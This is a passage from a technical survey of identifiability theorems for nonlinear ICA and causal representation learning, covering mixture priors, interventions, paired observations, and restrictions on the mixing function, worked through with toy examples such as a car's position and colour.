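A single ReLU satisfies both parts. Every positive output comes from one input, and only the output 0 comes from infinitely many. The absolute value |z| fails the first part, because every positive output comes from two inputs. Kivva and colleagues give an example of the resulting failure, in which three equally likely clusters with means −2, −1 and 3 and equal variances give the same distribution of |z| as clusters with means −2, 1 and 3. The gaps between neighbouring means are 1 and 4 in the first case and 3 and 2 in the second, so no affine map turns one mixture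 into the other.

Under these assumptions, the data determine the distribution of the factors up to an affine map, even if the factors are dependent within each cluster. The proof uses a small region of pictures where both models' mixing functions are affine and one-to-one. In that region, the density of the pictures equals part of a Gaussian mixture density. Such a density is analytic, so any small part of it determines the whole mixture, including its clusters. Each model's affine map therefore turns its factor distribution into the same mixture, so the two factor distributions are related by an affine map.

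The proof must also show that there is a region where both mixing functions are one-to-one. It extends the density near a picture to the whole space and integrates it, which gives the number of factor settings that produce that picture. For example, if z is standard normal, the density of |z| near 1 is twice the normal density, and its extension integrates to 2. Two models with the same distribution of pictures must give the same count.

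Knowing the distribution of the factors is not enough to determine the factor values behind each picture, because two weakly injective models can have the same factor distribution and still assign different values to the same picture. If the mixing function f is also continuous and fully injective, then both f and the factor values behind each picture are identified up to an affine map.

Component-wise recovery requires two more conditions. The factors must be independent within each cluster, and there must be two clusters between which the variance of every factor changes by a different ratio. Suppose position and colour both have variance 1 in one cluster, and variances 4 and 9 in another. If the learned codes are Az + b, their covariance matrices in the two clusters are AΣ₁Aᵀ and AΣ₂Aᵀ, and

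(AΣ₂Aᵀ)(AΣ₁Aᵀ)⁻¹ = A(Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the ratios 4 and 9, and its eigenvectors are the columns of A. Since the eigenvalues differ, the eigenvectors are determined up to their lengths, so we know A up to the order and scale of its columns. If both variances in the second cluster were 4, both eigenvalues would be 4, every direction would be an eigenvector, and we could not detect a rotation.

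Two unlabelled clusters can therefore separate factors that needed five labelled rooms in the earlier theorems, but only if the mixing function is piecewise affine. Kivva and colleagues show that identifiability fails if either the mixing function or the prior is unrestricted. With a single cluster, their model is an ordinary VAE with a ReLU decoder, which is identified up to a rotation.

The restriction to piecewise affine functions is weaker than it looks, because large ReLU networks can approximate almost any function. For example, rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged but mixes the factors nonlinearly. A ReLU network cannot compute this map exactly but can approximate it very closely. A badly entangled model can therefore fit the pictures almost perfectly, and the theorem guarantees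 only that its fit is not exact.

Kivva and colleagues say it is an open question how much data would be needed to detect the difference, and they caution that real processes may not be piecewise affine. In 50 small simulations where they could compute the likelihood exactly, the true parameters were always the unique best fit. The networks had only one layer of ReLU units, so these results provide little evidence about large decoders.

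### Exchangeable data

In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025) trace many identifiability results to one property of the data. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability. By a theorem of de Finetti, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a parameter θ were drawn first and each observation were then drawn independently given θ:

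p(x₁, …, x_N) = ∫ ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | θ) p(θ) dθ.

In the toy car example, θ contains the means and variances for one room. If θ never varied, all the pictures would be independent draws from one distribution and the impossibility proofs would apply. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues prove that θ must vary for the contrastive theorems with exponential families to hold, including an earlier one that uses segments of a time series as the auxiliary variable. They also prove that variation in θ can reveal which of two observed variables causes the other.

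These theorems require θ to vary, but variation alone is not sufficient. In the rooms where position and colour share the same mean and variance, θ varies but a rotation still goes undetected. Variation in θ also does not explain the mixture-prior theorem. Without room labels, the pictures in that theorem are independent draws from one distribution, and identifiability comes from the form of the prior and the mixing function.

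The paper also shows that a change in the factors can be equivalent to a change in the mixing. Suppose the standard deviation of the car's position is 1 in one room and 2 in another. We can instead say it is 1 in both rooms and the renderer doubles the position in the second room before drawing the picture. Both descriptions give the same pictures, so the same identifiability theorem applies.

The paper illustrates this with brain scans. The usual theorem would apply to data from patients with different conditions, while the equivalent version would apply to one patient's condition measured by several diagnostic methods. However, the proof covers only changes that transform each factor separately before a common mixing function, and two diagnostic methods may differ in much more complicated ways.

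### Are the assumptions plausible?

Independence given u is a strong assumption. Most groups of patients contain people of different ages, and older patients may have more severe disease. If age and severity are two of the factors, they remain dependent within each group. Finer grouping might remove the dependence, but only if someone has recorded the right variable.

Conditioning on some auxiliary variables can also make independent latent variables dependent. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner suggest using class labels, text that accompanies an image, or the stimulus in a brain-imaging experiment, among other options, but warn against using a function of the observation itself. Suppose position and colour are independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂, and someone labels a picture "striking" when z₁ + z₂ is positive. Among the striking pictures, the correlation between position and colour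 is −0.47, because a car that is far to the left must be very blue to get the label. Labels that people assign by looking at the pictures could have this problem. Conditions that exist before the observation, such as the room or a randomly assigned treatment, are safer.

Some theorems drop the independence assumption but give a weaker conclusion. *ICE-BeeM* requires an observed u but allows the factors to be dependent given u, and Kivva and colleagues explain that it still achieves affine identifiability. The affine version of the mixture-prior theorem requires neither independence nor an observed u.

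The theorems with an observed u also assume that u affects the observations only through the factors, so f must be the same in every condition. This often fails when u is the hospital, because hospitals can differ in their scanners as well as their patients. It also fails when u is the room and each room has its own wallpaper, because the wallpaper changes the pictures without changing the car. We could count the wallpaper as another factor, but if it never changes within a room, it has no density given u and the theorems do not cover it.

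Enough variation may also be hard to find. The number of conditions needed grows with the number of factors, so ten normal factors with changing means and variances require 21 conditions. The distribution of every factor has to vary between conditions, and the variations must not all follow a common pattern. If the distribution of colours is the same in every room, the matrix L has rows of zeros and the theorem for the identifiable VAE does not apply, however much the positions vary.

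An invertible matrix may not be enough in practice either. If the mean position in room 1 were 0.01 instead of 1, L would still be invertible, but a picture with z₁ = 1.5 would be only 1.5% more common there than in room 0. Detecting such a small difference would take a very large number of pictures. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues point out that conditions of this kind give little practical guidance, and suggest that the matrix's condition number, which measures how close it is to being singular, could help determine the required sample size. Identifiability results usually assume infinite data, and the one exception they know of is *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022).

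### Binary data with an unrestricted factor distribution

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, regard auxiliary variables and mixture priors as restrictions that can be hard to verify. They leave the distribution of the factors almost unrestricted and ask how much ambiguity results. They study binary observations, which the theorems above do not cover. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their result extended to discrete data but later withdrew the claim.

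A typical application is an exam with p questions, each answered correctly or incorrectly. A student has hidden abilities z, and the probability of a correct answer to question j is

P(xⱼ = 1 | z) = g(βⱼ + αⱼ·z),

where g is a known increasing curve from 0 to 1. The number βⱼ describes how easy the question is, and the vector αⱼ describes how strongly it depends on each ability. Given the abilities, the answers are independent.

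The model is not exactly identifiable. Cui and Xu prove that, for almost every setting of the parameters, a change in the distribution of abilities can offset any sufficiently small change to the parameters. For example, we can make one question slightly easier and adjust the abilities so that every pattern of answers keeps the same probability. An exam with ten questions has only 1,024 possible patterns, while the distribution of abilities can change in infinitely many ways. Fixing the distribution's mean, variance and any finite number of further moments does not make the model identifiable.

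However, the ambiguity becomes very small when there are many questions. After the best rotation of the abilities, the parameters of any two models that fit equally well differ by at most a constant multiple of

exp(−c (log p)²),

where c is a positive constant. This bound falls faster than any power of p. Intuitively, a student's answers to a long exam determine the abilities quite accurately, which leaves little freedom to adjust their distribution. The distribution of abilities is harder to determine, with an ambiguity of order 1/√p, so a tenfold reduction in the bound takes a hundred times as many questions.

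The bound assumes that the number of abilities is known, that the parameters are bounded, that the questions together depend on every ability, and that extreme abilities are rare. The first assumption matters because an extra ability with a weak influence on the answers can be indistinguishable from a change in the distribution of the others. Since c is unspecified, we cannot tell from the theorem whether 50 questions are enough for a particular exam. Removing the remaining rotation requires further assumptions, such as those of linear ICA.

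This approach replaces assumptions about the factors with the strong assumption that the mixing function makes each answer depend on a weighted sum of the abilities through a known curve. It applies to a VAE for binary data if the decoder has a single layer, but not if the decoder is deep.

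## Theorems for static data: interventions and paired observations

Most of the component-wise theorems with auxiliary variables assume that the factors are independent within each condition. This assumption fails whenever one factor affects another. Suppose the toy car has heat-sensitive paint that turns bluer as it cools, and a fan cools the right side of the table. The car is then usually bluer when it is further to the right. *Causal representation learning* is the task of recovering such factors, and the causal links between them, from observations such as pictures.

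In a structural causal model, each factor is a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. For the car, the simplest version is

z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = z₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal variables. Ordinary pictures cannot reveal this structure. As von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out, a model could use ε₁ and ε₂ as its factors and move the causal link into the mixing function. Its factors would be independent, and it would produce exactly the same pictures.

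Interventions provide the missing information. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) defines two kinds. A perfect intervention fixes a factor, or replaces its mechanism with one that does not depend on its original causes, as when someone repaints every car with ordinary paint in a random colour. A perfect intervention that sets the factor to a constant, such as painting every car the same red, is a *do* intervention. A soft intervention may change the mechanism while keeping some of the dependence, as when someone turns down the fan.

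The theorems apply to a baseline data set and others collected after interventions. As with auxiliary variables, the mixing function must be the same in all of them. The pictures are not paired across data sets, and there is usually no record of which factor an intervention changed. However, most of the theorems require each intervention to change the mechanism of only one factor.

### Linear mixing

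Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied linear causal models with linear mixing. Suppose two sensors replace the camera and record

x₁ = −2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = 3z₁ − z₂.

Position is then x₁ + x₂ and colour is 3x₁ + 2x₂, but the learner does not know these formulas. The learner can estimate the precision matrix Θ, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. For normal data with mean 0, the log density is −½xᵀΘx plus a constant. In the baseline data,

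xᵀΘx = z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)² = (x₁ + x₂)² + (2x₁ + x₂)².

The table lists the rows of the precision matrix in three data sets.

| Data set | Precision matrix | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (5, 3), (3, 2) | |
| Variance of position reduced to ¼ | (8, 6), (6, 5) | (3, 3), (3, 3) |
| Cars repainted, so colour is an independent standard normal variable | (10, 7), (7, 5) | (5, 4), (4, 3) |

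The intervention on position replaces z₁² with 4z₁² and leaves the other term unchanged, so the first difference corresponds to 3(x₁ + x₂)². This is a multiple of a single square, so it reveals the position, x₁ + x₂.

Repainting replaces (z₂ − z₁)² with z₂², so the second difference contains two squares and has rank 2. Squires and colleagues proved that the rank is 1 if the target has no causes and 2 otherwise. The learner can therefore tell that position affects colour.

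To find colour itself, the learner uses the fact that x₁ + x₂ has variance 1 in the baseline data and contributes (x₁ + x₂)² to the formula. Subtracting this from the formula for the repainted cars leaves

9x₁² + 12x₁x₂ + 4x₂² = (3x₁ + 2x₂)²,

which exposes colour. Subtracting it from the baseline formula leaves (2x₁ + x₂)². That combination is ε₂, the part of colour that position does not explain, so it also gives the strength of the causal link.

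With more factors, the algorithm starts from those without causes and follows the graph from cause to effect. Baseline data and one perfect intervention per factor identify the graph, the intervention targets and the factors, up to order and scale.

If nobody repaints the cars, a model with the independent factors x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ fits both remaining data sets exactly, because position and ε₂ stay independent when only the variance of position changes. Squires and colleagues proved that, for any number of factors, such failures can occur in the worst case if even one factor lacks an intervention. If repainting were the only intervention, we could still infer from the rank of 2 that colour has a cause, but their preliminary computations suggest that the parameters would remain undetermined.

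Soft interventions give less information. Suppose someone turns down the fan instead of repainting, so that z₂ = 0.5z₁ + ε₂. A model may then use z₂ + az₁ as its second factor for any number a, with a causal link of strength 1 + a before the change and 0.5 + a after it. Repainting rules out any nonzero a, because the link must have strength 0 afterwards.

One soft intervention per factor generally identifies only each factor's ancestors (its direct and indirect causes). If position affects temperature and temperature affects colour, we cannot tell whether position also affects colour directly. If the interventions change only the variance of the noise, even the ancestors remain unknown, because a model with the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ as its factors still fits.

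### Nonlinear mixing with some restrictions

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) keeps the mixing linear but allows any causal model. One perfect intervention per factor is again enough. Soft interventions again reveal the ancestors, and also the whole graph if the causal model is sufficiently nonlinear.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows polynomial mixing. If the learned decoder is also a polynomial of the same degree, a perfect fit already identifies the factors up to an affine map. The argument resembles the one for normal factors with changing means and variances. With one factor and degree 2, both the code ẑ and its square must be at most quadratic in z, so ẑ must be linear in z. The theorem requires at least as many measurements as the polynomial has terms, which is 286 for ten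 factors and degree 3.

One *do* intervention per factor removes most of the remaining ambiguity. If every car in a data set is the same red, the learner searches for a combination of codes that is constant across that data set. A combination that included position would vary, because the cars still stand in different places. The learner therefore recovers the factors up to order, shift and scale, with no assumption about the graph and only mild conditions on the support of the factors. The theorem also applies when the red cars are selected from ordinary pictures rather than produced by an intervention.

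Other interventions can help by changing which combinations of values can occur. For example, a strong fan might allow only blue cars on the right. If turning it down lets every colour occur at every position, the possible pairs of position and colour fill a rectangle. Mixing the two factors would distort this rectangle, so they can be separated even though colour still depends on position. With more factors, this may separate only groups of them.

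Ahuja and colleagues proved that many *do* interventions per factor allow approximate recovery of the factors when the mixing function is not a polynomial. In their experiments with pictures of two balls, the MCC was between 0.33 and 0.43 with one intervention per factor and between 0.81 and 0.88 with nine.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) restricts the factors instead. The mixing function can be almost any smooth injective function, but the causal model must be linear with normally distributed noise. Baseline data and one perfect intervention per factor then identify the factors up to order and scale.

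Their proof uses the ratio of a picture's densities in two data sets. As with the identifiable VAE, the effect of the mixing function on volume cancels. When the variance of position falls to ¼, the log of the ratio to the baseline density is log 2 − 1.5z₁². When someone repaints the cars, it is ½z₁² − z₁z₂. Such log ratios are always quadratic in the factors. Buchholz and colleagues proved that, with an intervention on every factor, two models can agree on all the log ratios only if a linear map relates their factors. The linear theorem of Squires and colleagues then completes the argument.

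Soft interventions still give recovery up to a linear map, and they reveal the ancestors if no intervention changes only the noise. *Do* interventions are sufficient for polynomial mixing functions but not here, because the pictures of red cars come from a single slice of the factor space, and a more general mixing function can behave differently away from that slice. Buchholz and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that the assumption of normal noise cannot simply be dropped to allow any distribution.

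### No restriction on the form of the mixing or the causal model

Comparing densities still works when the mixing function is any smooth invertible function and the causal model takes any form. The general theorems then use two perfect interventions per factor. Suppose someone repaints the cars in colours drawn from N(0, 1), and later in colours drawn from N(1, 1). Position has the same distribution in both data sets, so the log of the density ratio is z₂ − ½, which depends on colour alone. Comparing repainted cars with the baseline would not isolate colour, because colour depends on position in the baseline.

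von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that one such pair of interventions per factor identifies the graph and the factors, up to order and a separate one-variable transformation of each factor. No further interventional data can remove that ambiguity. The density ratio must always rise or always fall with the factor, and the learner must know which two data sets share a target, but baseline data are unnecessary. For two factors, they also proved that baseline data and one perfect intervention each are enough, apart from coincidences in which a model with the targets swapped happens to fit.

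Because the scales are arbitrary, the recovered model cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention in the original units. It still gives the correct strength of each causal link, measured by how much cutting the link changes the distribution of the factors.

In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved that for interventions on single factors, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing every target, apart from the names of the factors. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) had already proved, in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, that two perfect interventions per factor are sufficient even without knowing which interventions share a target. Their algorithm compares the gradients of the log density in different data sets.

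### Changes that affect several factors

Experiments rarely offer such clean interventions. RNA interference, for example, reduces a gene's activity but doesn't remove the influence of the genes that regulate it. If ordinary paint were glossier than heat-sensitive paint, repainting would also change the mixing function.

The assumption that each intervention has a single target can be partly tested. In the linear case, if the difference between the precision matrices has rank above 2, the intervention changed more than one mechanism. A rank of 2 or less does not prove that it changed only one, because an intervention on two causally unrelated factors can also give rank 2. Squires and colleagues applied their method to about 90,000 lung cancer cells, treating each of 83 mutations of one gene as an intervention on a single hidden variable. They describe the output as exploratory.

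The theorem of Ng and colleagues (revised slightly in 2026) allows interventions to be soft, to change several factors at once and to have unknown targets. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. However, the theorem requires each factor to equal a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and these functions cannot all be linear. A second version allows the size of the noise to depend on the causes.

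The direction of a causal link leaves a trace in the log density of the factors. If z₂ = m(z₁) + ε₂ for a curved function m, the log density is

−½[z₁² + (z₂ − m(z₁))²] + constant.

Its second derivative is −1 everywhere with respect to colour, but varies from point to point with respect to position. The proof uses this difference to find a factor that affects no others, removes it, and repeats the procedure on the rest.

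The theorem recovers the whole graph, but a learned factor may still include any direct cause of the true factor that also directly affects everything the factor affects. Colour affects nothing, so position meets this condition trivially, and the learned factor for colour may include it. The theorem recovers position separately, up to a one-variable transformation.

The main drawback is the number of data sets required. By the paper's formula, two causally linked factors require at least 8. Ten factors in a chain require at least 56, and ten factors that each depend on all the earlier ones require at least 284. Two perfect interventions on each of ten factors would require only 20 data sets. The paper's simulations had three factors, so they do not show whether the method is practical for larger graphs.

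### Paired observations

A pair of pictures can show the same scene with some factors exactly unchanged. Such pairs are more informative than two unmatched data sets because they show what changed in each case.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) followed their impossibility theorem for unlabelled pictures with *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, which showed that such pairs can be enough. The two pictures differ in a fixed number of independent factors, and nobody records which ones. Suppose exactly one of position and colour changes in each pair, and we require each pair to leave one code coordinate unchanged. A code that separates the factors meets this requirement, but the rotated code (0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂, 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂) does not, because both coordinates change even if only the colour does. The set of unchanged factors must vary enough between pairs to single out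 each factor.

Researchers can also make pairs by augmentation, for instance by recolouring or cropping a picture. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the unchanged factors content and the others style. They train an encoder to give both pictures in a pair the same code while spreading the codes as evenly as possible. A code that depended on style would differ within pairs, and a code that discarded content would be less spread out. The method block-identifies the content under smoothness assumptions if the number of content factors is known.

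Content factors may depend on each other and may affect style, so the theorem covers a car whose position affects its colour. But it does not guarantee that the encoder separates the factors within the content block, and the code loses whatever the augmentation changes. An encoder trained on recoloured pictures could capture the car's position but not its colour.

In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) studied pairs in which every factor may change slightly. Their factors z are uniformly distributed on a sphere, and the partner z̃ has density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so nearby partners are more likely. The encoder learns to recognise a picture's true partner among unrelated pictures, scoring each candidate by the dot product of its code with the picture's code. With unlimited data, the best score is log p(z̃ | z) − log p(z̃),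 up to a term that is the same for all candidates. Here, that difference equals κ z·z̃ plus a constant.

With suitable scaling, the dot product of two codes therefore equals the dot product of the true factors. A map that preserves all dot products is a rotation or a reflection, so the encoder inverts the mixing function up to a rotation or reflection. A second theorem recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale when they fill a bounded region and the distribution of partners has no rotational symmetry. Neither assumption about the factors is easy to check for photographs.

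Whether paired observations are available depends on the field. A researcher can make a pair by recolouring a photograph, but sequencing a cell's RNA usually destroys it, so biologists can rarely measure the same cell before and after an intervention.

### The invariance principle

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* treats 30 earlier results as special cases of one theorem. The theorem requires the encoder to preserve enough information about the observation, and part of its code to satisfy an invariance that holds for some of the true factors. In paired pictures, for example, the unchanged factors have equal values. After an intervention on one factor, the factors it does not affect keep the same distribution. In time series, some factors may keep the same transition probabilities. The theorem gives block identifiability of the invariant factors, and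 invariances that hold for different blocks can separate the factors further.

The invariance must fail for any function that includes one of the other factors. Requiring equal values within pairs usually satisfies this condition, because a code that includes colour changes when the colour does. Requiring equal distributions is less informative. In the linear example, position follows N(0, 1) before and after repainting, but z₁ − 2z₂ also keeps its distribution, N(0, 5), so looking for a combination with an unchanged distribution would not be enough to find the position. The method of Squires and colleagues avoids this problem by also using the intervention on position.

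The invariance does not have to come from a causal intervention. In a synthetic experiment from the paper, methods designed for interventions needed only the corresponding invariance in the distributions. Selecting red cars from ordinary pictures works for the same reason. Recovering the causal graph, however, often requires interventions or other causal assumptions. In either case, the researcher must know which observations share an invariance.

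The table compares the main theorems. "Any" mixing function means any smooth invertible one, and "rescaling" may be nonlinear.

| Result | Mixing function | Factors | Data | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear causal model | Baseline and one perfect intervention per factor | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues, 2024 | Linear | Any causal model | One perfect intervention per factor | Order and scale |
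| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any causal model | Baseline and one *do* intervention per factor | Order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any | Linear causal model with normal noise | Baseline and one perfect intervention per factor | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any | Linear causal model with normal noise | Baseline and one soft intervention per factor | Linear map |
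| von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023 | Any | Any causal model | Two perfect interventions per factor, pairing known | Order and rescaling of each factor |
| Varıcı and colleagues, 2023 | Any | Any causal model | Two perfect interventions per factor, pairing unknown | Order and rescaling of each factor |
| Ng and colleagues | Any | Nonlinear causal model with normal noise | Many data sets with soft or perfect interventions | Order, rescaling and mixing with some direct causes |
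| Locatello, Poole and colleagues | Any | Independent | Pairs that differ in a few factors | Order and rescaling of each factor |
| Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues | Any | Content may affect style | Pairs made by augmentation | Any invertible map within the content block; style is lost |
| Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues | Any | Uniform on a sphere | Pairs with similar factors | Rotation or reflection |

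## Theorems for static data: restrictions on the mixing function

Auxiliary variables, interventions and paired pictures all add information to the data. Someone with only a single set of unlabelled pictures can instead restrict the mixing function, as linear ICA does. It is hard to find a restriction that real processes might satisfy and that still excludes models which mix the factors.

Most of the proposed restrictions concern the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ. Column j describes how the observed variables respond to a small change in factor j, and row i describes how observed variable i responds to each factor.

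### Perpendicular columns

In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) assume that the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian are exactly perpendicular at every setting of the factors. They motivate independent mechanism analysis (IMA) with a party where several microphones record several people talking at once. Each speaker's column depends on where that person stands, and nobody coordinates the speakers' positions. The columns should therefore resemble random directions, which are usually almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

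The columns of the Jacobian J are the edges of a box with volume |det J|. If they are perpendicular, the volume equals the product of their lengths, and otherwise it is smaller. The IMA contrast measures the difference:

C = E[Σⱼ log ‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖ − log |det J|].

It is zero only if the columns are perpendicular almost everywhere. Reordering the factors or transforming each one separately does not change it.

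Gresele and colleagues proved that the percentile-rank construction, which turns any data into independent variables, has a positive contrast C if some of the observed variables depend on each other, so it can be distinguished from a true model with C = 0. Under stronger assumptions, they also excluded most solutions that convert the factors to normal variables, rotate them and convert them back. In their simulations, penalising C in the training loss improved the recovery of five and seven factors. But other wrong solutions might exist, and *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that IMA alone gives full identifiability.

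If the true mixing function violates the assumption, a wrong solution can have a lower contrast than the true one. The helpline from the earlier example records the total length of a call, z₁ + z₂, and the waiting time, z₁. The columns are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart, and the contrast is 0.35. The alternative description, by total length and share of the call spent waiting, has a contrast of 0.13.

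The angles between the columns also depend on the units of the observations. Suppose two speakers have the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Doubling the volume of one microphone changes the columns to (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are no longer perpendicular.

The original theory assumes as many observed variables as factors, which is unrealistic for images. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends it to cases with more observed variables than factors.

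### Conformal maps and local identifiability

A conformal map preserves angles between small movements. The columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and, at any one point, have equal lengths. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that a conformal mixing function allows three or more independent factors to be identified up to order, sign, shift and a common scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian and the densities are reasonably smooth. For two factors, their theorem requires each factor to lie in a bounded interval and have a density between two positive bounds.

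This result covers few functions when there are as many observations as factors. By a theorem of Liouville, the only conformal maps in three or more dimensions are combinations of rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform scaling and inversion, which sends each point x to x/‖x‖². The class is much larger when there are more observations than factors.

For the wider class that IMA allows, Buchholz and colleagues proved only local identifiability. Suppose a known mixing function changes gradually while the columns of its Jacobian stay perpendicular. If we always know the function near the edge of the factor space, unlabelled data determine how it changes everywhere else. Unrestricted functions lack this property, because we could gradually twist a small disc inside the factor space without changing the distribution of the data.

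The theorem still allows wrong solutions that can't be reached by gradual change. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, then the distance of the point (x₁, x₂) from the origin and its direction are also independent. The mixing function's Jacobian has perpendicular columns in both descriptions, so IMA can't distinguish them. Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional and conjecture that typical models in this class are identifiable.

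They also showed that preserving volume does not guarantee even local identifiability. With three factors, conformality imposes five equations on the Jacobian at each point, whereas volume preservation imposes only one.

### Mixing functions that nearly preserve distances

An isometry preserves distances as well as angles. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that with as many observed variables as factors, isometries are just rotations, reflections and shifts, so linear ICA already covers them. With more observed variables than factors, isometries can be curved, just as a sheet of paper can be rolled into a tube without stretching.

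Nelson and colleagues allow a little stretching. Their theorem applies to autoencoders and works as follows.

1. The true mixing function g is smooth and one-to-one, and for nearby factor settings z and z′ it satisfies ‖z − z′‖/(1 + δ) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + δ)‖z − z′‖. Mathematicians call such a function locally (1 + δ)-bi-Lipschitz. With δ = 0.1, a small change in the factors changes the picture by between 0.91 and 1.1 times as much. The learned decoder satisfies the same bound, and the factors and codes each fill a convex region.
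2. The autoencoder reconstructs every picture perfectly. The decoder can therefore produce every picture that g can, and applying g and then the inverse of the decoder takes the true factors to the codes.
3. This combined map changes small distances by a factor of at most (1 + δ)². Because the regions are convex, we can add up small steps along straight lines, so the same limit applies to large distances.
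4. By a theorem from geometry, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, which must be a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts. The error is at most ε = c√(2δ + δ²)Δ, where Δ is the diameter of the region and c depends only on the number of factors.
5. The true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, with variance 1. Linear ICA can therefore find the remaining rotation, which leaves only order and sign undetermined. The error grows to at most Kε + K′ε², for constants K and K′ that depend on the codes and the ICA method. This step also requires ICA to converge to a clearly defined optimum.

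The proof suggests the simple method of training an ordinary autoencoder and applying linear ICA to its codes. Nelson and colleagues report competitive scores on standard benchmarks.

The theorem guarantees that the error vanishes as δ approaches 0, but the bound is very loose. For three factors, c is about 18.8, so the bound on the rotation step is smaller than the diameter only if δ is below about 0.0014. The bound is therefore uninformative for the 10% distortion in the example, although the actual error might be small.

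Nelson and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a white square that slides across a black background. When the square moves slightly to the right, a thin strip along its right edge turns white and an equally thin strip along its left edge turns black. The area that changes depends on the square's size but not on its position. If the size is fixed, equal movements produce equal changes in the picture, so the mixing function is an isometry up to a constant scale. This result holds when the square's sharp edges are slightly blurred, distance is measured along the path of intermediate pictures, and the square stays inside the frame.

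If the size varies too, the same movement changes more of the picture when the square is large. The distance the picture moves is proportional to the square root of the size. Between the smallest size R₀ and the largest size R, this distance varies by a factor of √(R/R₀), which is 2 if the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest. The mixing function is still bi-Lipschitz, but δ is now 1 and the bound is too weak to be useful. If the square could shrink to a point, no finite δ would be enough.

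Changes in size and position alter the picture in perpendicular directions, and both effects depend on size in the same way. The mixing function is therefore conformal once size is measured in suitable units. The theorem of Buchholz and colleagues then covers this example even when size varies a lot, provided that position and size are independent and the learned decoder is also conformal.

### Sparse dependencies

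Another approach restricts which observations depend on which factors. Suppose soundproof panels stand between three speakers and three microphones, so each microphone picks up only two speakers.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Microphone 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Microphone 3 | yes | no | yes |

A "yes" means that the corresponding entry of the Jacobian is nonzero for some settings of the factors. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, require that for every factor, some set of observations has only that factor in common. Here, microphones 1 and 3 have only Ann in common, microphones 1 and 2 only Ben, and microphones 2 and 3 only Cara. If the learned model has no more dependencies than the true one, the independent factors are identified up to their order and a one-variable transformation of each.

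To see why, suppose the learned coordinate for Ann also changed Ben's signal. That coordinate would affect microphones 1 and 3, which pick up Ann, and microphone 2, which picks up Ben. The learned model would then have at least seven dependencies instead of six.

This argument assumes that effects never cancel. A coordinate could raise Ann's signal and lower Ben's so that microphone 1 records no change. The percentile-rank construction produces such coordinates. Microphone 1 depends on one of them, microphone 2 on two and microphone 3 on three, which makes six dependencies again, so a preference for sparse models would not be enough to reject this wrong solution. Zheng and colleagues exclude such cancellations with a technical assumption that they expect to hold almost always.

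The condition can also be restrictive. With two factors and two observations, it holds only if each observation depends on a single factor, so there is no mixing to undo. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the approach to cases with more observations than factors.

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, allow the factors to be correlated but require each factor to have at least two "anchor features", observations that depend on that factor alone and in the same way as each other. The microphones in the table include no anchors, but two identical microphones clipped to each speaker's collar might qualify. Under further assumptions, the researcher can identify the anchors from the covariance matrix of the data, so they need not be known beforehand. In a simulation with seven observations and two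 factors with a correlation of 0.6, their sparse VAE recovered both factors, while an ordinary VAE recovered only one well.

A fixed pattern of dependencies is plausible for genes, each of which takes part in a few biological processes, or for words that belong to a few topics. Moran and colleagues consider it unreasonable for images, because a pixel has no consistent meaning across pictures. If the toy car can appear anywhere, every pixel depends on both the car's position and colour. Zheng and colleagues are more optimistic about images, based on their experiments. Additive decoders restrict how pictures depend on the factors in another way, by drawing each object separately and adding the results.

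### Partial recovery

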